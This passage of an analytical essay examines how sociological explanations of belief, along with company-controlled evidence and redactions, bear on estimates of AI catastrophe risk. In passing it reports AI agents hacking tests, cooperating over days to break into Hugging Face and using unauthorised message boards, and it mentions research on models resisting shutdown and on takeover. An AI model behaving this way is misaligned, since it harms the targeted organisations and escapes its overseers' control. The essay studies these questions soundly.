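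Another argument is that cheating on a test is far from taking over the world. A takeover would require AI systems to coordinate for a long time, keep their plans secret and overcome organised resistance. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did cooperate for days, so one of those requirements is closer to being met. But an attack on one company is still far from a permanent loss of human control, and nobody knows how to calculate the probability of such a loss from the frequency of such attacks. This seems to be the best reason to distrust a precise high estimate of the risk, and it applies equally to a precise low one.

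Sceptics also point to failed forecasts. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing its full GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

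These examples justify doubt about anyone who names a date. They are less useful for judging whether a catastrophe will ever happen, because no one would be alive to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Forecasts of smaller steps are a fairer test, and some have done well. In *AI #181*, Mowshowitz judged that what *AI 2027* predicted for 2026 had mostly happened. He is himself worried about AI catastrophe, and the AI takeover in the scenario comes later, so his judgment supports the scenario's account of how fast AI is improving more than its ending.

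### Who saw the evidence

Almost all the evidence about the most advanced models comes from the companies that make them or from outsiders who needed those companies' permission. A sociologist would record who had access, who paid and what the companies withheld, and an assessor needs the same facts to decide how much to trust the evidence.

Anthropic first found three of its four hacking incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while preparing material for METR, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, and it then discovered the fourth. So the public count of incidents was too low until an outside evaluator became involved. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. That is evidence in its favour, though the company ran the search itself, partly by using Claude to review the transcripts.

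The company also explained the incidents differently to different audiences. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes complaints from the critic Nathan Calvin, who notes that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were a result of the faulty setup "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. An assessor who had read only the letter would have counted the incidents as evidence about security and missed what they showed about the models.

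In the Hugging Face case, three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR (2026). OpenAI did not pay METR for the work. But the agreement between them covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated, and nearly all the data came from a single week, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, so their silence about them is not evidence that the safeguards were good.

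Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. A favourable review is weaker evidence under such terms, because the public might never see an unfavourable one. This review was critical, and Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted it, which is some evidence that it wasn't using its rights to suppress criticism. Anthropic could also review and edit METR (2026), a summary of tests on the later model Mythos 5.1. METR was unpaid, but it relied largely on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

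Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would forbid such relationships. These ties could make METR reluctant to criticise Anthropic, although its October review was critical. They might also have the opposite effect, since people who share an office and a worry about AI may find the same threat models convincing and overlook the same weaknesses in them.

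Redactions matter most when they hide how fast AI is improving. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed up research. In August it told the public that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the warning threshold.

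METR studied the speed-up separately in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That may well be true, and publishing the evidence might even have increased the risk. But if the July models were safe mainly because of their limited abilities, the public needs to know how quickly those limits are disappearing, and outsiders can't check METR's answer.

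Jurkovic and colleagues read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, and these made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who has read only the public version should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that Anthropic's safeguards would fail, though it is hard to say by how much without seeing the examples.

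## When explaining a belief turns into an argument against it

People who can't see the redacted parts of a company's risk report have to rely on those who can, so they have good reason to ask why those people believe what they do. The answer can become a debunking explanation, which gives the cause of a belief as a reason to doubt it. Someone might say, for example, that safety researchers fear AI because a foundation pays them to. How much doubt this should raise depends on the explanation's assumptions. Sociologists began to notice this problem in their own work in the early 1980s.

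### A drug that stayed the same

Steve Woolgar went to McGill University as a visiting professor in 1979, just after he and Latour published their study of the Salk Institute's hormone laboratory. He had to teach a course on social problems, a subject new to him, with help from a graduate student, Dorothy Pawluch. In *The Value of Strident Agnosticism* (2022), Woolgar recalls that the textbooks usually started with an accepted definition of a problem, such as crime or drug use, and then discussed solutions. Constructionist sociologists instead asked how people had come to see something as a problem.

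One of their examples was the change in attitudes to smoking marijuana over several years. The constructionists said that the drug itself had not changed, so the new attitudes must have had social causes, and they looked for these in the interests of the groups involved.

In *Ontological Gerrymandering* (1985), Woolgar and Pawluch pointed out that a sociologist who argues that only attitudes to marijuana changed is relying on a claim about the drug. He treats what police officers, doctors and campaigners say about marijuana as claims to explain, but he says in his own voice that marijuana stayed the same and expects readers to accept this as a fact. If he treated his own statement like theirs, he could no longer show that only the attitudes had changed.

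Ontological gerrymandering means treating some claims as socially constructed while taking others as fact without saying so. The term compares this to politicians drawing electoral boundaries to suit their own party. *The politics of methodological reality practices of everyday life* quotes Woolgar and Pawluch's description of the practice as the "selective application of relativism".

*The Constructionist as Claims-Maker?* (Puddephatt, 2021) describes another version of the argument, in which the sociologist says that a problem is shrinking while concern about it grows. For example, falling rates of car accidents might seem to show that growing alarm about accidents has nothing to do with how dangerous the roads are. This version also requires the sociologist to assert a fact about the world, in this case that accident rates are falling.

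Such facts can turn out to be wrong. Woolgar acknowledges that growers may have made marijuana stronger since the 1970s, which weakens the example. Puddephatt discusses a more instructive case, the sociologist Stephen Pfohl's 1977 study of child abuse. Pfohl argued that parents had long beaten their children, but doctors began to treat this as a medical problem only in the 1950s. He explained the change by the interests of specialists such as paediatric radiologists, who had no close ties to the parents. Puddephatt replies that X-rays also revealed lasting injuries that earlier doctors could not see. The radiologists therefore had new evidence, even if they also had a professional motive.

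A sociologist could make Pfohl's mistake with AI by arguing that the technology was no more dangerous in 2023 than in 2020, so publicity and money must explain the sharp rise in alarm about it. The claim that the danger stayed the same is a first-order assessment. Supporting it would require comparing the AI systems of both years, and companies had released much more capable ones in between. Researchers have also developed new tests, which, like the X-rays, can reveal problems that were there before. Publicity may still have mattered a great deal, but the sociologist can't show this by assuming that nothing else changed.

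Every explanation has to take something for granted, though. The sociologist Joel Best argued in 1993 that constructionists need some facts about the world, partly to notice when people's claims depart from them. Woolgar and Pawluch had already suggested that it may be impossible to argue about society without some gerrymandering. Woolgar still thinks so, and recommends determined agnosticism rather than trying to eliminate the gerrymandering. Puddephatt draws the opposite lesson, that sociologists should make their own claims about the world openly and take responsibility for them.

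For a live dispute, a more modest test is whether the participants disagree about the fact the analyst takes for granted. A sociologist who assumed that marijuana hadn't become stronger was taking a side if campaigners against the drug were saying it had, but the assumption did little harm if everyone agreed with it.

### Interests as plain facts

Woolgar first aimed this criticism at the strong programme, in a 1981 article on using interests to explain scientific knowledge. He objected that the Edinburgh sociologists treated scientific knowledge as something people construct, but treated the interests behind it as simply there. Looking back, he accuses the early field of "wanting its ontological cake and eating it too".

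MacKenzie's history of the Pearson–Yule dispute is open to an objection like the one Yule made to Pearson. Pearson inferred a hidden quantity, resistance to smallpox, from a table of patients who had recovered or died. Yule objected that nobody could use the table's four numbers to check whether that quantity existed. MacKenzie also inferred something he couldn't observe, the interests of the professional middle class, from what its members wrote and did. A critic could ask how he had checked that those interests existed.

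MacKenzie could reply that historians find evidence of interests in letters, budgets and careers, just as they find evidence of anything else. This seems a good answer, so Woolgar's criticism doesn't rule out explaining beliefs by interests. But analysts need evidence for such explanations, and must accept that people may dispute what someone's interests are.

People disagree about what is in AI companies' interests. Talk of extinction might attract investors by making a company's products sound powerful, but it might also frighten customers and bring regulation. An executive's interests also depend on whether the risk is real, because an executive who would die in the catastrophe has a strong interest in preventing it. An analyst who says that executives warn of extinction only because it is good for business may therefore have already assumed an answer to the question of whether the risk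 is real.

### The culture of AI safety

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied people who worry about AI. An epistemic culture is a community's way of producing and checking knowledge. The team argued that several overlapping groups had merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community". The groups included effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of people in the far future.

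Ahmed and colleagues studied four sites where this community recruits members and produces knowledge: online forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus reading group, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risks, and then realises that the community that shaped these decisions is also influencing journalists and governments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings that close-knit networks and shared jargon give the community influence, but that its members rely heavily on trust and reputation and may come to think alike.

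In their introduction, Ahmed and colleagues leave open whether the risk of extinction is real, writing that members of the community want to reduce "what they view as" the long-term dangers of AI. But they treat the concerns of the rival AI ethics community as real, describing them as "well-documented, present-day harms". Woolgar and Pawluch call this kind of uneven treatment ontological gerrymandering.

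It is a mild case, because both communities accept most of the facts that the team takes for granted. Interviewed in *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed mentions face recognition systems that misidentify people and can lead to wrongful arrests. Few safety researchers would deny that such harms are real, but they would dispute that this settles which danger deserves more attention. The contrast in wording could suggest that it does, even though nobody could have documented human extinction, however likely it was.

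Ahmed and colleagues set other communities aside because, they say, they want to give a "rich analytical description" of AI safety in particular. This is a reasonable limit for one paper, and they don't present the paper as a symmetrical comparison. But without a comparison, readers can't tell which of the habits they describe are peculiar to AI safety and which are common to any small field trying to grow.

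The paper's own publication shows why a comparison would help. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on ideology and power in AI. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, says that she asked around for work on power that had not found a publisher, and that the contributors then reviewed one another's papers. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, wanted the reviewing to be supportive because earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the AI community. None of this is improper, but a sociologist could describe the special issue in the same words that Ahmed and colleagues use for AI safety, which they say is sustained by "mutually reinforcing community-building and knowledge production practices".

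A study of AI ethics would also find disputed concepts. Burrell says researchers usually took algorithmic fairness to mean giving everyone a fair share of some resource, such as money or opportunity. She was more concerned that automated decisions were replacing people's ability to decide for themselves. So people who agree that AI is already causing harm can still mean different things by "harm".

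Ahmed has given several reasons for studying AI safety. She told Hendrix that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through a fund connected with his exchange, FTX. She had met members of the community as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to know how their ideas were reaching people outside it. The team asked themselves why the study would matter if the community had dissolved a year later, and answered that it would still show how hype about AI works and what it can lead people to accept. The community kept growing after FTX went bankrupt.

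In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says she was puzzled that the idea of artificial general intelligence received far more money than work on "everyday social harms that we already know AI causes". Her puzzlement is a good reason to study the people who attracted the money, but it also shows where she thinks the money should have gone.

She has been open about that view. On the podcast she called much of the recent alarm hype, and asked "what does it mean to produce knowledge on something so speculative?" She told Hendrix that lawmakers were giving in to a "manufactured urgency". Holding such opinions needn't make her study unfair. Ahmed also supported her advice to lawmakers with an argument about the risk itself. She said that instructions for making biological weapons have been on the internet since it began, but that having instructions is not the same as being able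 to make a weapon. People can assess that argument without knowing her motives or those of AI safety researchers.

The paper itself connects culture and truth more cautiously. According to the abstract posted by Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating these claims". This is right if it means that people should find out who checked a claim and how. A forecast that only the forecaster's friends have examined deserves less trust than one that opponents have tried and failed to refute. But somebody still has to check the forecast itself to evaluate the claim.

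The findings can also help improve safety research. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treats the reliance on trust and reputation as a problem and proposes a code of conduct. Researchers would have to share their materials publicly and report what happened when others tried to break their systems, so that outsiders could challenge their results. People have equal reason to want this whether they consider the risk very serious or imaginary.

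### A review of 81 papers

Bareis and colleagues go further than Ahmed's team by concluding that policymakers need not prioritize futures in which AI escapes human control. They argue that regulators have limited attention and need to know whether such futures are plausible. To examine good arguments, they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases with strict standards for including journals.

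At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81 papers in the final set and recorded how it defined AI, how it treated probability, and whether it discussed the material conditions AI development needs.

They describe their aim as "a scientific critique of the prevalent positions" and say they will look for what those positions ignore. They don't claim to be symmetrical, so it would be unfair to fault them for not being so, but we can still ask whether their conclusion follows from what they found.

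Bareis and colleagues make some first-order arguments. They object, for example, that many of the papers assume machines will become conscious as their performance improves, and that none explains how. This is a serious fault in those papers. But an AI system wouldn't need to be conscious to take control from people. Bareis and colleagues themselves quote Leonard Dung's definition, on which a dangerous system would have to be better than humans at things such as planning, persuasion and hacking. None of these obviously requires consciousness, so the objection doesn't affect Dung's version of the argument.

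Bareis and colleagues also discuss how the papers persuade people. They say that probabilities give the papers' authors an "aura of perceived objectivity", and that talk of a sudden breakthrough makes readers feel that time is short. Both observations may be correct, but neither is evidence against the risk. A warning that time is short creates that feeling whether or not the warning is true. Reassuring numbers sound objective too. One paper in the review suggests that a certain kind of AI system could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent, which looks even more precise than most of the alarming figures.

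The verbs in the review are less even-handed than those in Ahmed's paper. Writers who expect a catastrophe "speculate", "stipulate" and "proclaim", while the sceptical philosopher David Thorstad "points to concrete bottlenecks" in computing, which implies that the bottlenecks exist. They may well be real, but people in the dispute disagree about how far they will limit AI.

Bareis and colleagues also offer a list of questions to help readers spot weak arguments about existential risk. One is whether authors or their organisations have a personal, financial or political interest in "drawing attention to AI development". The list has no matching question about those with an interest in playing down the dangers, such as a company that wants to avoid safety tests. Adding one would be easy and would make the list useful for judging both sides.

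The 81 papers are also a poor sample of the case for AI risk, because many people who argue that the risk is real publish outside the databases. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the databases miss some views, but they say this is mainly because critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere.

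The review narrowed its sample further by including only papers that used a phrase such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI" and had existential risk as their main subject. An experiment on whether a model resists being switched off might not qualify, even though it tests one step of the argument for catastrophe. The search also took place nearly two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The review gives good reason to think that the academic literature of the time was often careless, but someone could accept this and still believe the risk is high, based on evidence the literature did not contain.

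### What debunking does to an estimate

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from, but the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. Someone who looks at a clock showing four and then learns that it stopped last week no longer has a reason to think it is four o'clock, though they haven't learned that it isn't. A successful debunking explanation likewise removes the reason for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

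Suppose an assessor has read the public evidence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. That is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that a group of well-informed people are alarmed. In her judgement, such people are four times as likely to be alarmed if the risk is serious as they are if it isn't. Statisticians call this figure the likelihood ratio, and she can use it to revise her estimate:

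new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The new odds are 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 in 13, or about 31 per cent.

Suppose a sociologist shows that social causes fully explain the alarm. These people would have been just as worried if AI were safe, because their friends were worried and their jobs depended on being worried. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the assessor's estimate returns to 10 per cent. It falls no further, because her own reading of the evidence is unaffected. To push the estimate below 10 per cent, the sociologist would have to show that people are less likely to be alarmed when the danger is real, which would be very surprising.

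The same calculation applies to sceptics. Suppose another well-informed group is unworried, and that such people are only a quarter as likely to be unworried if the risk is serious as if it is not. From a starting estimate of 10 per cent, the odds become 1 to 36, or about 3 per cent. Debunking the sceptics, by showing that social causes fully explain their confidence, therefore raises the estimate back to 10 per cent.

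An assessor who has heard from both groups can reach very different conclusions depending on which group she discounts. The figures below are based on the assumption that the two groups formed their views independently.

| Whose testimony she counts | Odds | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Neither group | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Only the alarmed group | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Only the sceptics | 1 to 36 | 3% |

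In this example, her estimate is the same whether she believes both groups or discounts both equally. If she discounts only one, her estimate can be 3 or 31 per cent, depending on which, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

The example is simpler than real life, because social causes rarely explain a belief completely. Woolgar remembers an Oxford seminar where the philosopher Bill Newton-Smith jokingly asked how much he would have to pay David Bloor to believe that a fact was true. A bribe has nothing to do with whether the fact is true, but training and friendship may, since a worried friend may pass on good evidence. If social causes explain only part of the alarm, the likelihood ratio might fall from 4 to 2, and the assessor's estimate would be about 18 per cent.

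Studies of a community can also show when people are counting the same testimony twice. Suppose an assessor starts with an estimate of 10 per cent. If two experts become alarmed independently, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, the estimate rises to 64 per cent. If the second is alarmed only because she trusts the first, her testimony adds nothing and the estimate should be 31 per cent. The work of Ahmed and colleagues could help an assessor most here, because close-knit networks make such copying more likely. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. Outsiders who don't know about these connections may mistake one opinion for several.

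If the assessor based her original 10 per cent on what alarmed people had told her, debunking their testimony would lower that figure too, to whatever she would have thought without them. She can avoid this by basing the original estimate on evidence she has examined herself. But the public can't examine much of the evidence about the most advanced AI systems, so many people's estimates depend heavily on testimony, and a successful debunking could change them a great deal.

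### Why symmetry gets in the way of debunking

To debunk the alarm completely, an analyst has to show that people would have been alarmed even if AI were safe. That requires some idea of what they would have seen in that case, such as whether the tests would have gone differently and whether anyone would have noticed. An analyst who has set aside the question of whether AI is safe can't rely on any claim that presupposes an answer to it. A strictly symmetrical study therefore can't contain a complete debunking.

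The symmetry principle also requires her to look for the same types of cause behind the sceptics' beliefs. If she finds that friends, employers and evidence influenced both groups, readers have no reason to discount only one group's beliefs. She could hardly argue that social causes discredit beliefs in general, because the reflexivity tenet requires her to look for the social causes of her own.

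An analyst who asks the same questions about both sides may get different answers. She might find that the alarmed group had read the test logs and the sceptics hadn't, or that one group's funder punished people who changed their minds. An assessor could then reasonably trust one group more than the other. This would be a fair use of the study, because the analyst didn't decide in advance whose beliefs had bad causes.

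So the charge of genetic fallacy applies to selective studies. If a study explains only the alarm, and readers conclude that the alarm is unfounded, they have moved from the first row of the table above to the fourth without noticing. Ahmed and colleagues don't make this mistake in describing their findings, but they leave readers free to make it. Bareis and colleagues are more open to the charge because they use observations about rhetoric and interests to support a conclusion about how plausible the risk is. Their arguments about resources and consciousness, right or wrong, are not genetic fallacies.

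### Explaining the critics

People worried about AI also explain their opponents' beliefs by motive. An advocate of AI safety might say that engineers dismiss the danger because their salaries depend on doing so, or that scholars of AI ethics dismiss it because they are competing for the same money. The scholars' own statements could support the second explanation. Ahmed has complained about the funding gap, and Metcalf told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits were spending $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, and asked, "How much oxygen is that taking up?"

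Even if rivalry fully explained the scholars' scepticism, that would show very little about AI. An assessor who had lowered her estimate to 3 per cent on their word should return to her original 10 per cent, not go up to 31. The advocate would still have to answer Ahmed's argument about biological weapons, perhaps by showing that AI systems can help with practical steps that written instructions leave out. Likewise, Field's suggestion that some experts doubt the risk because they don't know the research may be a reason to give their doubts less weight, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous.

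A motive is especially easy to find when it would explain whatever people did. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Meta's leaders did not. Bareis and colleagues say that powerful companies promote the idea of artificial general intelligence "to bolster the value of their companies", which could explain the signatures. A safety advocate could say that Meta's leaders refused to sign because they wanted to protect their company's value by avoiding regulation. All four companies wanted to make money, so that motive alone can't explain why they acted differently. Someone would have to show that signing was more profitable for three of them than for Meta.

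The timing of a belief can also count against such an explanation. Émile Torres, a critic of AI safety who spent ten years in the movement, told Hendrix that profit is at most half of the explanation for the leading AI companies. Torres says two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, started the company because they already thought that the creation of superintelligent machines would be the most important event in history, and that the machines might destroy humanity by accident. If so, DeepMind's value can't have caused their belief, although it may influence what they say in public now. Torres considers the belief dangerous and wants policymakers to know where it came from. A safety advocate could use the same history to argue that the founders' warnings are sincere.

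## Whether an analyst can stay neutral in a live dispute

Torres tells DeepMind's history as a critic, but people on the other side can use that history too. Partisans can also use the work of a scholar who takes no side. In *Captives of Controversy* (1990), Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin argued that this happens so regularly that sociologists of live disputes should give up the idea that they are neutral observers. Each had tried to study a public controversy from outside and had become part of it.

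### A virus, fluoride and vitamin C

Scott studied the Australian Animal Health Laboratory, which the government built to diagnose livestock diseases from abroad. In 1981, before it opened, farmers learned that the national research organisation, CSIRO, had permission to import live foot-and-mouth virus. An outbreak would have closed Australia's export market for meat and livestock. Supporters said the laboratory couldn't work properly without the virus. Opponents, including some scientists, disagreed and said any risk was too great.

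Scott had no stake in the outcome and no expertise in animal health. One of her first contacts was an opponent with inside knowledge, who told her which documents to request. CSIRO let her read its files on condition that she clear anything she wrote on the subject with the organisation, then repeatedly challenged her conclusions. One supporter of the laboratory called a paper of hers a "mischievous beat-up", while farmers' groups circulated her papers and invited her to speak.

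Some of the supporters' anger may have been an ordinary reaction to criticism rather than a response to symmetry, because Scott wrote much more about their motives than about the farmers'. Scott says she was correcting an imbalance, since the supporters had dismissed the farmers as emotional and she showed that politics and values had influenced the supporters too.

Martin studied the dispute over adding fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay. Most sociologists before him had assumed that fluoridation was scientifically correct and asked only why people opposed it. Some advised supporters of fluoridation, as in the article "How to lose a fluoridation referendum". Martin examined the scientific claims of both sides. He wrote to 51 people in 11 countries and received 36 replies, at similar rates from supporters and opponents. Some opponents then sent him articles, comments and names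 of people to contact, but no supporters did.

He then interviewed 17 people in Australia and sent them a draft paper. Later he asked for comments on a book manuscript.

| | Supporters of fluoridation | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewed | 11 | 6 |
| Commented on the draft paper | None (two replied, asking him to leave them out) | 5 of 6 |
| Commented on the book manuscript | 4 of 12 | 3 of 3 |

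These numbers are small, and Martin's reputation may explain part of the difference. He had given a talk about the suppression of scientists who opposed fluoridation. One supporter of fluoridation who had seen a report of the talk told Martin during their interview that he knew what the study would conclude.

An earlier case suggests that symmetry wasn't essential either. In the early 1970s Edward Groth assessed the scientific evidence on both sides of the fluoridation debate himself, without following the symmetry principle. Opponents of fluoridation eagerly sent him information, while supporters tried to discredit him. The supporters seem to have objected to any study that took the opponents seriously, whatever its method.

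Richards studied Pauling and Cameron's claim that vitamin C could control cancer, which the Mayo Clinic's trials had not supported. She compared how doctors evaluated vitamin C with how they evaluated a conventional cancer drug and interferon, a much-publicised new treatment, and sent her paper to both sides. Cameron replied that he might have written it himself. Charles Moertel of the Mayo Clinic admired the first part, about the case for vitamin C, but called the second part, about orthodox cancer research, a diatribe. He accepted her method when she applied it to his opponents but not to his own side.

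Pauling and Cameron gave Richards an office at their institute and several months with their files, including hundreds of letters. The director of the National Cancer Institute was too busy to see her and sent a stand-in, who gave her an hour. Richards realised that this unequal access could also harm the vitamin C side, because she could describe their private motives in detail but not those of their opponents.

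Pauling began to cite Richards's work in lectures about what he called the Mayo Clinic "fraud". When the US Office of Technology Assessment drafted a report on unconventional cancer treatments, Richards submitted an objection that the draft was not symmetrical. She had set out as a neutral analyst but was now trying to change an official document in the dispute.

### Which side a symmetrical study helps

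Scott and colleagues concluded that people in a dispute may use any sociological study of it as a resource. They argued that a symmetrical study is "almost always more useful" to the side with less scientific authority, and that this side is also more likely to try to recruit the researcher. They also concluded that the researcher's work changes the dispute, for example by giving participants information they did not have.

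The conclusion about authority makes sense if most of what people read about a dispute is a sociology of error, which uses social causes to explain only the beliefs considered wrong. Compared with that, a study that treats both sides alike gives more credit to the less respected side and less to the other. Both sides may therefore think the researcher is biased, even if she isn't.

An earlier study, Collins and Pinch's *The construction of the paranormal* (1979), had met the same response. It examined the dispute between orthodox scientists and parapsychologists, who investigate claims of psychic powers. Collins and Pinch said they were neutral about whether such powers exist and that the question didn't matter to their analysis. Parapsychologists praised the paper, while critics of parapsychology accused them of "selective reporting". Three other sociologists, Michael Mulkay, Jonathan Potter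 and Steven Yearley, later argued that Collins and Pinch had adopted the parapsychologists' terms and point of view.

Research on laetrile, another disputed cancer treatment, seems to contradict the conclusion that symmetrical studies help the weaker side. James Petersen and Gerald Markle said their approach was symmetrical, yet the American Cancer Society used their work against laetrile. Scott and colleagues reply that the work wasn't really symmetrical, because it described the tactics of laetrile's supporters as political and those of its opponents as scientific. That may be true, but if sociologists call a study asymmetrical whenever it helps the stronger side, no case could count against the conclusion. In a fair test, someone would judge how symmetrical a study was before learning who had used it.

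In *Captivity and Commitment*, Martin (1998) defended the conclusion but stressed the words "almost always". He also distinguished scientific authority from money and power. The sociologist Malcolm Ashmore had imagined dying smokers suing a tobacco company, and suggested that a symmetrical study might help the company. Martin agreed that it might, because a tobacco company is rich but has little scientific authority.

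Martin had faced a similar problem. In Australia in the 1980s, the people with more scientific authority held that repetitive strain injury was real and that work caused it. He and Gabriele Bammer wanted to write a symmetrical study that would support that view against companies and governments trying to limit payments to injured workers, but they concluded that the companies and governments would be more likely to use it. So symmetry doesn't reliably help the people with less power.

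Martin's notes cite seven cases in support, but he, Scott and Richards had worked on five of them. The conclusion is therefore a reasonable starting expectation for a study, but not an established pattern.

### Collins's reply

In *Captives and Victims* (1991), Collins agreed that participants in a dispute will always draw a neutral study into it and see the study as favouring the weaker side. He had reason to agree, since he was a methodological relativist whose work on parapsychology had met that response. He rejected only the conclusion that trying to be neutral is pointless, because he saw neutrality as a rule for doing research that does not guarantee how the research will affect the dispute.

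Collins compared the problem to research on poverty. A government may call sociologists subversive for reporting that conditions are worse than they appear, but the sociologists would be foolish to accept the label. He also noted that some scientists had left nuclear weapons research because they feared its consequences, although these had not affected how they worked. He didn't mind comforting parapsychologists, but he worried that charlatans would use his research, much as deniers of climate change have since used ideas from science studies.

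This worry was separate from the accusation by Mulkay, Potter and Yearley that Collins and Pinch had done the research badly. Collins thought he could refute the accusation by pointing to the research itself, but a researcher has no comparable defence against how other people use a study.

Martin, Richards and Scott (1991), in *Who's a Captive?*, answered that a researcher's method affects whom she can talk to and what they will show her. They also argued that choosing symmetry can't be neutral if the researcher knows which side it usually helps. They noted that funding and careers influence which methods researchers use. Pesticide companies, for example, pay for certain types of research on pesticides. They doubted that looking neutral makes scholars more influential, and suggested that committed scholars and activists may have had more effect on problems such as poverty and war.

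Collins is right that a study can be useful to one side without being biased. An accurate opinion poll may encourage the leading candidate's supporters even if the pollster asked everyone the same question. If we called every useful finding biased, we could no longer use the word to distinguish careless research from careful research. The argument about funding doesn't change this. Money influences which studies exist, but a reader has to examine a particular study to find out whether money distorted it.

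Martin and his colleagues are right about access. Collins separates how researchers work from the effects of their work, but people in a live dispute react while the researcher is still gathering evidence. Moertel's letter convinced Richards that he would not cooperate further, so the reaction to her first paper limited what she could learn for later ones. Even a fair-minded researcher can write a lopsided account if only one side cooperates. Reporting who refused to help, as Martin did, at least lets readers allow for what is missing.

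Neither Collins nor his critics fully win the argument about choosing a method. A researcher who can foresee that a symmetrical study will help one side of a dispute is partly responsible for that help, and Collins's example of scientists leaving weapons research supports this. But a sociology of error would help the other side, and so might silence. Since every option has effects, having them is no special reason to reject symmetry. Neither Collins nor his critics offered much evidence on whether appearing neutral makes scholars more influential.

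### The divided field of AI risk

In the 1990 cases it was fairly clear which side had scientific authority. This is harder to say about AI risk, because the AI safety and AI ethics communities disagree about what the main dangers are.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate the two communities are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. Of the collaborations, 83.1 per cent were between authors from the same community. The figure would have been about 50 per cent if authors had ignored the division.

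The division is probably less sharp than this suggests. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had work that matched both safety and ethics keywords. The reported figures fit together exactly without a separate category for these authors, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller either left them out of the 83.1 per cent or assigned each to one side.

Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect the communities. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. So most of this concentration arises because a few scientists have very many co-authors, and little of it comes from the division between safety and ethics. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared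 with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels, which is better evidence of separation.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely discuss each other's positions, even when they study similar problems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to score 3,555 papers on how far they engaged with the other community and combined its concerns with their own. They classified 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 32 papers were in "radical confrontation", their term for attempts to discredit the other side, which was more common among ethics papers than safety papers. They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper on bias in hiring software may have no reason to discuss an AI takeover.

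Roytburg and Miller leave it to sociologists and anthropologists to ask whether the AI safety and AI ethics communities can be brought closer together. They note that AI ethics draws partly on STS, so a sociologist of science who took up the question might not look like an outsider. Safety researchers might assume that she was on the ethics side before reading anything she had written, just as the fluoridation supporter thought he knew what Martin would conclude.

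AI researchers might also refuse to talk to a sociologist for reasons unrelated to authority. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to place less value on research with human subjects, which includes interviews, and worked less often with people from other disciplines. Any who ignored the sociologist's letters might feel that her study threatened their standing, or might just think that interviews are poor evidence.

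### Who has less authority

If the 1990 conclusion holds for AI risk, the same symmetrical study could help different sides in different places. The predictions that follow are untested.

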